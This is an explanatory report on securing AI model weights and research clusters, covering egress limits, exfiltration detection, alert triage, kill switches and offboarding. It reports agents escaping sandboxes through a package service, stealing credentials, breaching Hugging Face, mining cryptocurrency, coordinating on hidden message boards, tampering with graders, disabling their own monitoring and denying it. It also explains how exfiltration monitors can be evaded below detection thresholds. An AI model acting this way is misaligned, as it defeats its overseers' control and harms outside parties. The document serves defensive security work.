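Weight storage and customer traffic need separate paths. The storage system should be able to send weights to the serving machines but have no route to the internet. That internal connection has to be fast, or each new instance would take hours to load, so the strict limit on transfer speed belongs at the outer boundary. The serving machines should be able to send answers only to the company's API gateway, which rejects anything that doesn't look like an answer to a customer's request.

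The company can then limit how fast each server on the customer path sends data. If 500 servers share the work, each sends an average of 74 kilobits per second. With a cap of 200 kilobits per second on each server, a thief who controls one server would need more than 15 months to send the full file, but one who controls all 500 would need less than a day. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total and an alert when many servers approach their caps at once.

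The company can further reduce outbound traffic by not sending customers anything they don't need, such as a model's hidden reasoning. Images, voice and video are much larger than text, so a company that offers them should set separate limits for them and keep the text limit low.

### Checking the answers themselves

Once the other routes are closed, a thief who controls a serving machine could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers. The total volume would stay normal, so bandwidth limits wouldn't reveal the theft.

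Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose to detect this by running some requests again. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should give almost the same answer. The check has three steps:

1. The company's API server records each prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact version of the model and its software.
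2. A separate, trusted server runs a random sample of these requests again and compares the tokens.
3. The security team investigates differences that are too large to be accidental.

Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In the tests, about 2% of tokens could have come out another way without any tampering. A thief can hide data only in variation that the checker accepts, which limits how much can get out.

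Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 real user prompts. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data without being flagged. At that rate, the theft would take more than 200 times as long. For the product in the earlier example, the full file would take about 500 days to steal, and a compressed file might take 10 weeks, which still leaves a security team a good deal of time.

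Checking also takes little computing. The trusted server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. If the company checks 1% of its traffic, this should add well under 1% to the computing it uses to serve customers.

False alarms are more of a problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. For a company that checks a billion tokens a day, a 0.01% rate would produce 100,000 false flags a day, and a rate near 1% would produce up to 10 million. Either is too many to review by hand. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

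Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to solve this problem. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.) Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, from earlier answers only. It resembles a gambler who keeps betting that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200.

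The alarm sounds at 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 0.5% if q is right. Adding another 0.5% for the risk that q is wrong brings the limit to 1%, however long the monitor runs. Ordinary alarms have no such limit, because even a very rare false alarm will eventually happen if the company checks often enough.

Between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one difference, so a difference alone is weak grounds for suspicion. The monitor therefore gives more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. It computes seven versions of the score, each with a different threshold, and averages them.

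The results depended heavily on whether the thief knew the seed. When the thief didn't know it, the monitor caught the thief in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A simple rule based on the 2025 paper raises the alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. It missed this thief completely and gave a false alarm on every honest stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose that rule themselves, since the 2025 paper didn't specify one. The 1,000 streams are resampled from a much smaller set of real answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be.

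A thief who knows the seed can make the hidden data look more like rounding error. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the monitor still caught every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but it caught only 5.6% of those that leaked 0.010. On the 30-billion-parameter model used for the 2025 paper's main result, it caught none of the leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

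A leak of 0.030 bits per token is almost harmless for bulk theft. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would carry about 380 megabytes of hidden data, so a terabyte would take seven years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Checking answers can therefore protect the weights but not the passwords and keys on the same machine. The company should keep as few passwords and keys there as possible and make each expire quickly.

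Both methods assume that the checking server is honest, that nobody can alter its records, and that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. The 1% guarantee also depends on the prompts, model and serving software staying the same as when the company calibrated the monitor. Labs change their software often, so they would have to recalibrate the monitor after many updates.

The check also needs a copy of the prompt and answer, which some customers refuse to let an AI company keep. For those customers, the company could run the check within minutes and then delete the copy, but only if its contracts allow it.

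### The indirect route at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the flawed package service, which had a connection. The firewall rule for the agent's own machine was correct, but it didn't help once the agent could make another machine connect on its behalf.

To know what a job can reach, a company has to list the services the job can use, then everything those services can reach, and so on. If six of a cluster's 40 shared services can connect to the internet, the cluster has six indirect exits, and the security team should guard each as carefully as the main gateway.

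The company can split a package mirror into two services. One downloads packages from the internet and scans them. The other delivers them to the cluster and has no internet connection, so an agent that takes it over is still inside the network.

In August, OpenAI announced four changes to its research cluster networks. It listed them as already made, but described some of the work as still under way.

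The first measure is stricter isolation. OpenAI lets clusters connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and it is also limiting indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure, private links and other connected systems. This measure responds most directly to what happened in July, but it is also the hardest to finish because every new service can add another path.

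The second change strengthens the rules for high-risk or untrusted jobs. Technical controls now block all their internet access, direct or indirect, except through a cached service when a particular task needs it. Other research jobs can use the same service, and can sometimes fetch live pages through it, but only case by case. The distinction matters because requesting a live page sends data out of the network, while the service can show a stored page without contacting an outside site.

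Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the restrictions on outbound traffic. Further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary or opening a new way out. Without these controls, an agent that gained administrator rights could approve its own destination. The people and programs that run jobs on a cluster shouldn't be able to edit its firewall.

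The fourth change is layered monitoring. OpenAI uses several independent controls to detect attempts to get around the restrictions, successful or not. It also monitors approved connections for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual volume, which gives it some protection if it approved a destination by mistake.

OpenAI also said that high-risk jobs will run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those jobs can still reach. The plan is sound and addresses the actual failure. But OpenAI's old design also looked sensible on paper, and an announcement can't show whether the new one lets traffic out through a service that nobody thought of as an exit.

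### The alerts from Alibaba's firewall

Alibaba's AI agent ROME also surprised its developers during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that describes ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

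In the most serious case, an AI agent opened and used a remote-access connection to an outside address. It also used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and took computing power away from the training. Neither action was part of its tasks.

The firewall was useful because it was separate from the training system. The sandboxes Alibaba built for its agents have their own rules for outbound traffic, but whatever rules applied to these runs didn't keep the agent inside. The firewall didn't fully contain the agent either, since the agent managed to use its outside connection. But the firewall's alerts prompted the team to investigate, and they used the training records to find where to look.

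A bandwidth limit would probably have missed all of this, because mining needs a lot of computing but sends very little data, and a remote-access connection can send almost none. A limit low enough to protect a terabyte of weights still lets an agent send commands to someone else's server. Only restricting which destinations the agent can reach prevents that, so a company whose agents run code needs deny-by-default networking even if it has excellent bandwidth limits.

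The account comes from the developers, and outsiders can't check the logs. It is still fairly convincing, because the developers looked for more ordinary explanations first and the story doesn't make them look good.

### What researchers lose

Researchers constantly use the internet to get datasets, new software and other people's code, and a closed network slows much of this down. If a lab has 500 researchers and each needs a new destination or package approved every two weeks, there will be 250 requests a week. At 10 minutes each, these would occupy one full-time reviewer, a small expense for a lab of that size.

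The lab loses far more time waiting for answers. If half the requests hold up someone's work and an answer takes a day, the lab loses 125 working days a week, equivalent to 25 full-time researchers. If an answer takes an hour, the loss is equivalent to about three researchers. Review speed therefore matters more than almost any other detail of the system, and the lab should automate easy reviews, such as those for a new version of a package that is already in the mirror.

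Bandwidth limits also delay researchers who need to export large amounts of data. Moving 50 gigabytes of results out of the cluster at 10 Mbit/s takes 11 hours, even if nobody else is using the connection. Researchers should usually analyze the data inside the cluster and export only the charts, which takes a few seconds. This requires decent analysis tools in the cluster, so the cost of the limit includes providing them.

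Blocking internet access can also lead agents to try to get around the block. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that was impossible without several online files. The agent worked on the problem at length, then tried and failed to break into the package service to get online. A person would probably have reported the broken links instead. Before closing a network, a lab should check which tasks depend on it and either supply the files they need or remove the tasks.

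Agents can still misuse controlled web access. Later that month, other OpenAI agents that could reach the internet through the web cache found login tokens that people had accidentally published, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. Agents that need to read the web should get stored pages where possible, and the service should block requests that would log in to another site or change something on it.

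The limits on a machine's outbound traffic should depend on what it holds and what runs on it. A researcher's laptop with no weights on it can have ordinary web access, so the researcher can read papers and download code without connecting the cluster to the internet. Clusters that hold unreleased weights or run agents that execute code should have no live internet access by default. Some experiments will need an exception, and each exception should name the destination, the job and the date on which the firewall will close the connection.

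## Turning alerts into investigation and shutdown

Logs and firewalls only help if someone looks at what they record and stops the job when necessary. OpenAI received several warnings about its agents in the weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Its staff investigated some of the warnings competently, but the evaluations continued. A security team has to find the few alerts that matter among a great many, and it needs the authority to stop a job before it knows exactly what happened.

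### What sets off an alert

The simplest alert fires at a threshold, such as 100 refused connections from one machine in an hour. Anyone can see why it fired, but like a fixed spending alert, it also fires on legitimate bursts of activity and misses an intruder who stays at 99.

Anomaly detection instead compares activity with what is normal for that person, program or machine. If a service account that has only ever downloaded packages starts requesting lists of other accounts, three requests may be enough to trigger an alert. An alert of this kind finally led OpenAI to its agents on July 19, 2026, when a security tool detected unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the internal package service.

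Misbehaviour that nobody notices becomes part of an anomaly detector's baseline, just as it does with the seven-day spending average. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file of their own to the package service on April 20 and posted their first message to other agents there on May 12. A detector trained on June's traffic would have classified those messages as normal.

A decoy credential is a key or login that looks real but opens nothing and has no legitimate use. The security team leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a settings file on a research machine, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. Each location should have its own decoy, so the alert shows where someone found it. False alarms are few and come mostly from the company's own tools for finding exposed passwords, and the team can exclude those tools from the alerts.

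Decoys would have suited the July incident well, because the agents collected credentials and tried them. OpenAI has since listed "deception-based tripwires" among the mechanisms it is adding. Decoys don't catch an agent that already has the access it needs. An agent that has read the list of decoys can also avoid them, so the list shouldn't be in any repository that agents can read.

The fourth method is automated review, in which a model reads the record of an agent's session and judges whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. This is the only method that takes the task into account. Reading 1,000 files is normal for an agent reorganizing a code library and strange for one fixing a spelling mistake, although both produce the same count. Automated review is also the most expensive method, and the model can be wrong.

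### A thousand false alerts a day

Consider a company that runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. On an average day it flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and 1,000 of the other 999,990. The share of alerts that are real is

9 / (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

At 30 minutes each, the alerts take about 500 hours to review, or a day's work for 63 people. Improving detection to 100% would add one true alert and leave all 1,000 false ones, so the priority is to lower the false-alarm rate.

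The table compares this monitor with some alternatives. The second reviewer is a more capable model that checks every alert and is assumed to pass on 95% of true alerts and 2% of false ones. The figures for decoys are also assumptions.

| Method | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hours of review | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 9 | 1,000 | 505 | 1 |
| Looser threshold (99% detection, 1% false alarms) | 9.9 | 10,000 | 5,005 | 0.1 |
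| Stricter threshold (60% detection, 0.01% false alarms) | 6 | 100 | 53 | 4 |
| The monitor above, then a second reviewer | 8.6 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Decoy credentials alone | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |

The second reviewer is the best option, because it cuts the work to what two people can do in a day and loses less than half a true alert. But this result depends on the two models making different mistakes, and the second may well misjudge the same sessions as the first. If the second reviewer forwards 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, people have to spend 104 hours on them.

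Decoys miss most harmful sessions, but more than half of their alerts are real, so investigators should open decoy alerts first.

Harmful sessions often come in groups, which the arithmetic above doesn't account for. If 200 agents write to the same hidden folder, an investigator should get one case with all 200 sessions attached. If each session became its own case, the cases might be split among 30 people, who would close them because each shows only one agent writing one odd file.

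The team can also use what it knows about the work to set alert thresholds. The evaluation behind the July incident, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to work. Reviewers would therefore find more trouble per hour if the threshold were lower for long sessions on tasks that may be impossible.

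A company can't learn its detection rate from its alerts, because missed sessions don't produce any. Employee reports offer a rough check. If staff independently report 20 harmful sessions in three months and the monitor had flagged 16 of them, the estimated rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The estimate is probably too high, because employees mostly notice conspicuous cases, which a monitor also finds more easily. The four missed sessions are more useful than the percentage, because engineers can investigate why the monitor didn't flag them.

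### What OpenAI's monitors cover

Before July 2026, OpenAI already used models to monitor long-running sessions and the coding agents its staff used, but its monitoring of research runs had gaps. A company with such gaps could monitor its programmers' coding agents closely and still miss a group of agents in a hacking evaluation.

OpenAI's new system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass the session to a reviewer model, which examines the agent's reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to see it. The system now covers all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions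 during training*.

OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. The 30 minutes start when a detector flags the activity, so OpenAI can meet the target even if an agent misbehaves for two days before any detector reacts.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to the computing used to run all its models. That much extra computing creates pressure to leave low-risk work unmonitored, which requires someone to decide what counts as low-risk.

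There is some evidence that reading a model's reasoning works. When OpenAI reviewed its training and evaluation records, it found that its models had sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, for example by tampering with their own message logs. The models described this very explicitly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. A model that stopped writing down its plans would be much harder to catch this way. Detectors that inspect internal activity might still catch it, but this is not well established.

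### The warnings before Hugging Face

Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The agents had been using the package service, meant to supply software, as a message board where they requested files from one another and shared what they had learned.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about systematic probing inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. But the on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

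Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights and created an account on it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

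The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from those three days. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

The alert of July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident and had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

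By then, 55 days had passed since a team at OpenAI first saw the agents misbehave, and nine days since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Reaching that point would have taken longer without the preserved files and a victim willing to exchange findings.

### Why nobody stopped the runs

The alerts were easy to explain away because ExploitGym tests hacking. A responder who traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run had an innocent explanation for it, much as METR's staff did for their unusually high usage. If the responders mainly wanted to know whether an outsider had broken in, learning that the scan came from an internal evaluation would have reassured them. This is partly guesswork, because OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons.

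What responders learned also failed to reach their superiors. The responders knew about the message board by June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about it, or how significant the agents' messages were, during the response of July 5 and 6. At that point, the leaders needed their colleagues' notes from the earlier case rather than better detection tools.

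The problem also didn't fit within one team's usual work. Security staff normally look for flaws in software, while alignment researchers study why models behave as they do. An agent that takes over a package service to finish a test concerns both. OpenAI now says such behaviour doesn't always fit its traditional incident categories and can require several specialist teams.

The response in early July focused mostly on security. It repaired the service but did not change the models. OpenAI found that the agents that built a second message board on July 8 had been in training while the first board and its route to the internet were available. They already had the habit, and the repair made a familiar problem only slightly harder for them.

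Stopping a run also has a definite downside, while the harm from continuing is uncertain. An engineer who interrupts an important evaluation at night has to explain it to colleagues the next morning. But the loss is usually modest. Pausing a job on 1,000 accelerators for three hours, at $3 per accelerator-hour, wastes $9,000 of computing. By comparison, OpenAI's restrictions after July delayed its frontier research for weeks.

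The person on call should be able to stop any evaluation without asking, but restarting it should require approval. Each new alert should also automatically bring up earlier cases involving the same service. On July 5, this would have shown responders the June investigation before they started their own.

OpenAI is writing similar rules. It plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a job, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It also acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

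### Stopping jobs and removing access

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, gained full control of a machine in the cluster, and created an administrator account.

Responders first have to stop the jobs and prevent new ones from starting. OpenAI ended the active runs, then blocked ExploitGym from launching anywhere and removed it from the company's evaluation index. Responders should copy logs and disks as they go, but shouldn't leave an agent running to collect more evidence. If copying a machine's memory takes an hour, they should disconnect the machine from the network first.

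The team next disables or removes everything the agents created. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders ended six running containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. To do this reliably, the team needs control-plane logs that identify which resources an agent made.

Removing the agents' accounts isn't enough if they can make new ones. On July 13, agents obtained the package service's signing key, the secret it uses to mark a login as genuine, and left copies in the service's storage. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the key there and gave themselves administrator access again. Deleting the earlier accounts would not have prevented this. The team therefore has to assume that the agents read everything they could reach, and replace every key they could have read.

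Responders then turn to the machines. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the ones it knew the agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding takes longer than cleaning up, but an investigator can rarely prove that an attacker with full control of a machine left nothing behind.

OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model weights to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. Cloud storage usually encrypts a file with one key and then encrypts that key with a master key. Replacing only the master key takes seconds, but if someone may have copied a file's own key, the company has to re-encrypt the file. Re-encrypting 200 checkpoints of a terabyte each at 10 gigabytes a second takes about five and a half hours.

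Neither method affects an instance that is already running, because its weights are in the accelerators' memory in usable form. The jobs therefore have to stop first.

OpenAI has been bringing workloads back one at a time, with restrictions on the network, prompts and monitoring for each. That is better than what it did on July 7, when it resumed cyber evaluations a day after the repairs. A team should restart a job only when it can explain why the agents acted as they did. Knowing which flaw they used isn't enough, because they may find another.

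### The checkpoint still running on July 29

The low-traffic checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on July 29 had run for six days after the whole family of research models was supposedly off. There is no sign that it did any harm. The delay is still worrying, because OpenAI was searching hard at the time, with outside experts helping and executives receiving regular reports, and nobody would have been looking in an ordinary week.

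A search for copies should start with a record of each checkpoint's parent, so that the team can list every descendant, including fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on the original's answers. Comparing file fingerprints finds exact copies wherever they are, but misses any that have been converted to another number format or trained even slightly further. The team can then use storage-read logs to find which jobs loaded any file on the list, and accelerator memory readings to find copies that are running but get few requests.

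Two independent searches also give an estimate of how many copies both have missed. Suppose a search of the model registry finds 180 copies and a search of the storage logs finds 150, of which 144 are on both lists. The registry search thus found 96% of the copies in the logs. If it found the same share of all copies, there are about

180 × 150 / 144 = 187.5

in total. The two lists together contain 186, so one or two are probably still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, since a copy that someone made carelessly tends to be absent from both records. Even so, the calculation is a healthy corrective to a message saying that everything is off.

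Someone outside the team that owns the workloads should do the final check that they are shut down, because the team usually reports only on the ones it remembers.

### Half an hour to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's new rules reverse the decision of June 27, so responders no longer need proof of harm before they stop a run. When the company's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

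This is the most important change OpenAI made to its response. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, the pause would have come by about 13:03, allowing another half hour for the notice itself. That is about 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

But the rule can work only for a small number of alerts. With 1,000 false alerts a day, 21 people would have to be reviewing at all times, and each case they couldn't resolve would stop somebody's research. Responders under that much pressure will start to declare alerts false on weak evidence. OpenAI sensibly limits the rule to the most severe alerts, so much depends on how its system ranks them. The probing of June 27 might have ranked too low to trigger the rule.

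A responder who is "expected to pause" might also not answer the page, or answer it and choose to wait. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time.

Half an hour is still a long time for agents that work so quickly. On July 11, the agents shared credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines on the message board 26 minutes after first looking inside it. For a few kinds of activity, such as a job that holds unreleased weights using a decoy credential, the system should pause the job first and then page someone.

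### A central stop switch

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a faster way to carry out the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's software requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough to run.
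2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request. The engine then refuses all further requests with that ID.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The engine stores each permission briefly so that it doesn't have to check every time, and a stopped job can continue until the stored permission expires. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for quite a few commands. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

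Putting the check in the inference engine is a good choice. Researchers constantly change the code of their jobs, so a check placed there would eventually break or disappear. There are far fewer inference engines, and one team can maintain them. OpenAI's customer products already had central systems for taking a model down. Control Room adds this ability where it was missing, which is where the July incident happened.

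If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject every request until it is back. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days. One broken service can therefore halt all the company's research. Engineers will be tempted to build a bypass for such outages, and an intruder would look for that bypass first.

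Refusing a request stops a model from producing anything new, but it doesn't stop programs that are already running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model. In July, the agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands. Control Room could have prevented the agents from writing more commands, but the program would have stayed on the servers. Responders still have to end processes and close network connections.

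Control Room also can't refuse requests that don't reach it. An engineer or an agent could load a checkpoint with software that isn't connected to it, and OpenAI says it continually looks for models running outside the system. The forgotten checkpoint of July 29 would have needed a valid ID to answer even a few requests a week, and so should have been easier to find, but only if it ran on one of the connected engines.

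OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number it stopped by mistake, as CIOL also points out. The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop a job, and on July 19 that decision took hours.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today.

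This is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, and its engineers already knew in detail what the agents had done when they built the new monitors. It would be surprising if the monitors missed the incident. Replaying a single incident also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every session would pass the same test.

The timing is less impressive than it sounds because agents had already reached the internet on July 8, about three days before the breach. A warning of 30-odd hours fits the second escape, on the night of July 9, much better. If that is the escape it detected, the replay either missed the first one or left it out.

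OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly identified its cause but did not stop the run. Stopping it might not have prevented later runs from doing the same, but it would have given the company far more time than the new monitors are expected to provide. Since an alert can arrive and change nothing, the rule about pausing is a stronger reason to expect a different outcome than the replay, which shows only that an alert would have arrived.

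An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody had designed the monitors around it. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, during the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider reported. Starting a review within 18 minutes is a great improvement on 55 days, though one case proves little about the detection rate.

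### When agents interfere with the monitor

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Paging staff faster doesn't help with this, because a weakened monitor sends fewer alerts, which looks the same as having fewer problems.

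An agent should never have access to the monitor's settings or code, even if its task is to tidy up the repository that contains them. Investigators should work from logs that the agent couldn't edit and verify what the agent says about its own actions.

The security team can detect a failing monitor by feeding it harmless test sessions that imitate misbehaviour. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test whether its controls work. With 20 tests a day, a monitor that detects 90% of them will catch 18 on average. If the team investigates whenever the monitor catches 13 or fewer in a day, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 14 months. If detection falls to 50%, there is a 94% chance that the team finds out the same day. The tests have to vary and look like real sessions, or the monitor may keep detecting them while missing real misbehaviour.

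California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested this allegation, and the incidents could range from a serious break-in to an agent opening the wrong file. But if even a tenth of them resembled the July case, the company would have needed the pause rule many times in one year.

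OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, lists monitoring as one safeguard alongside alignment, sandboxes and systems that block dangerous requests. Monitoring should be one of several safeguards because a monitor with a 90% detection rate misses one harmful session in ten, and only the access rules and the network boundary limit what a missed session can do.

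## Ending a departing employee's access

Offboarding is the procedure that ends a departing employee's access and recovers company property. It has to close every route by which that person can reach the company's systems, and disabling their login closes only some of them. Monitoring is a poor substitute, because if the company forgets to revoke a key, the logs look much the same whether the employee used it before or after leaving.

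### What a disabled login leaves working

When someone signs in, the identity provider issues a token, which is a signed file. Services check that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, but many don't check whether the person still works there. If an engineer signs in at 16:55 for a 12-hour session, and the company disables her login at 17:00 but doesn't end the session, she can't sign in again, but the session still works until 04:55 the next morning.

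With an outbound limit of 10 Mbit/s, a departing employee could send about 54 gigabytes in 12 hours. That is only about a twentieth of a one-terabyte checkpoint, but it could include many documents.

Shorter sessions limit how long a departing engineer keeps access after the company disables their login. If tokens last an hour and renew automatically, the identity provider rejects the next renewal, so access ends within an hour. Some older services don't support such tokens, and the company has to end their sessions one by one.

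| What can outlast the login | Why it still works | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open session | The service accepts the token until it expires | Revoke the person's sessions at each service |
| API key | The endpoint checks only that the key is valid | Delete the key |
| SSH key | Each server has its own list of accepted keys | Remove the key from every server |
| Service account | It belongs to a program, so nobody disables it | Remove the person's right to use it and replace any key files |
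| Shared secret | The person may remember it or have a copy | Change it |
| Supplier account | Another company runs the login | Close it with the supplier |
| Unreturned device | It holds files and saved sessions | Lock it remotely and recover it |
| Running job or agent | It may have its own identity | Give it a new owner or stop it |

An SSH key is a file that lets an engineer log in to a server without a password. A copy of its public half can remain on a hundred servers after the company deletes the engineer's account. Many companies avoid this by using certificates that a central service issues each morning and that expire by evening, so they have no keys to remove from servers when an engineer leaves.

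Accounts with outside suppliers are easy to miss. A researcher may have a company account with a second cloud provider or a model-sharing site, and if she signed up with a separate password, disabling her work login doesn't end her access to it. She may also be the account's only administrator, in which case the company has to persuade the supplier to give it access.

### The key that deleted 456 servers

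Sudhish Ramesh worked on Cisco's platform team and had access to the AWS servers that ran Webex Teams, a product for video meetings and messaging. He resigned around April 2018. On September 24, he entered Cisco's AWS systems without permission and ran code from his Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines (servers that exist as software on shared hardware).

More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts went down for up to two weeks, according to the US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020). Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. Ramesh pleaded guilty and admitted acting recklessly. He was sentenced to 24 months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Cisco Employee Sentenced to Prison for Webex Hack*.

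ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* identifies the credential he used as his AWS key, though the Justice Department's announcement doesn't specify it. If ITPro is right, the key still worked about five months after he left, and a 90-day limit on the age of keys would have prevented the deletion even if Cisco had issued the key on his last day.

Recovering the former employee's laptop wouldn't have helped, since he ran the code from another company's cloud. Cisco could have blocked him by accepting the key only from its own network. It could also have required a second person to approve deleting hundreds of customer-facing servers, which would have protected it against current employees too.

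If the key sat unused all summer, a review of its activity 30 days after he left would have found nothing suspicious, but a list of his keys that still worked would have shown it immediately. A team should therefore check what access a former employee still has, as well as reviewing the person's past activity.

### What NIST and CISA tell companies to do

Control PS-4 in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, applies when someone's employment ends. It requires the organization to disable the person's access, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview, recover security-related property, and keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled. Disabling access and revoking credentials are separate requirements, so a company that only disables the login has met one of the five.

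AC-2, on managing accounts, requires the organization to tell account managers promptly when a user leaves or changes jobs. It also requires a process for changing the credentials of shared accounts when someone leaves the group that uses them.
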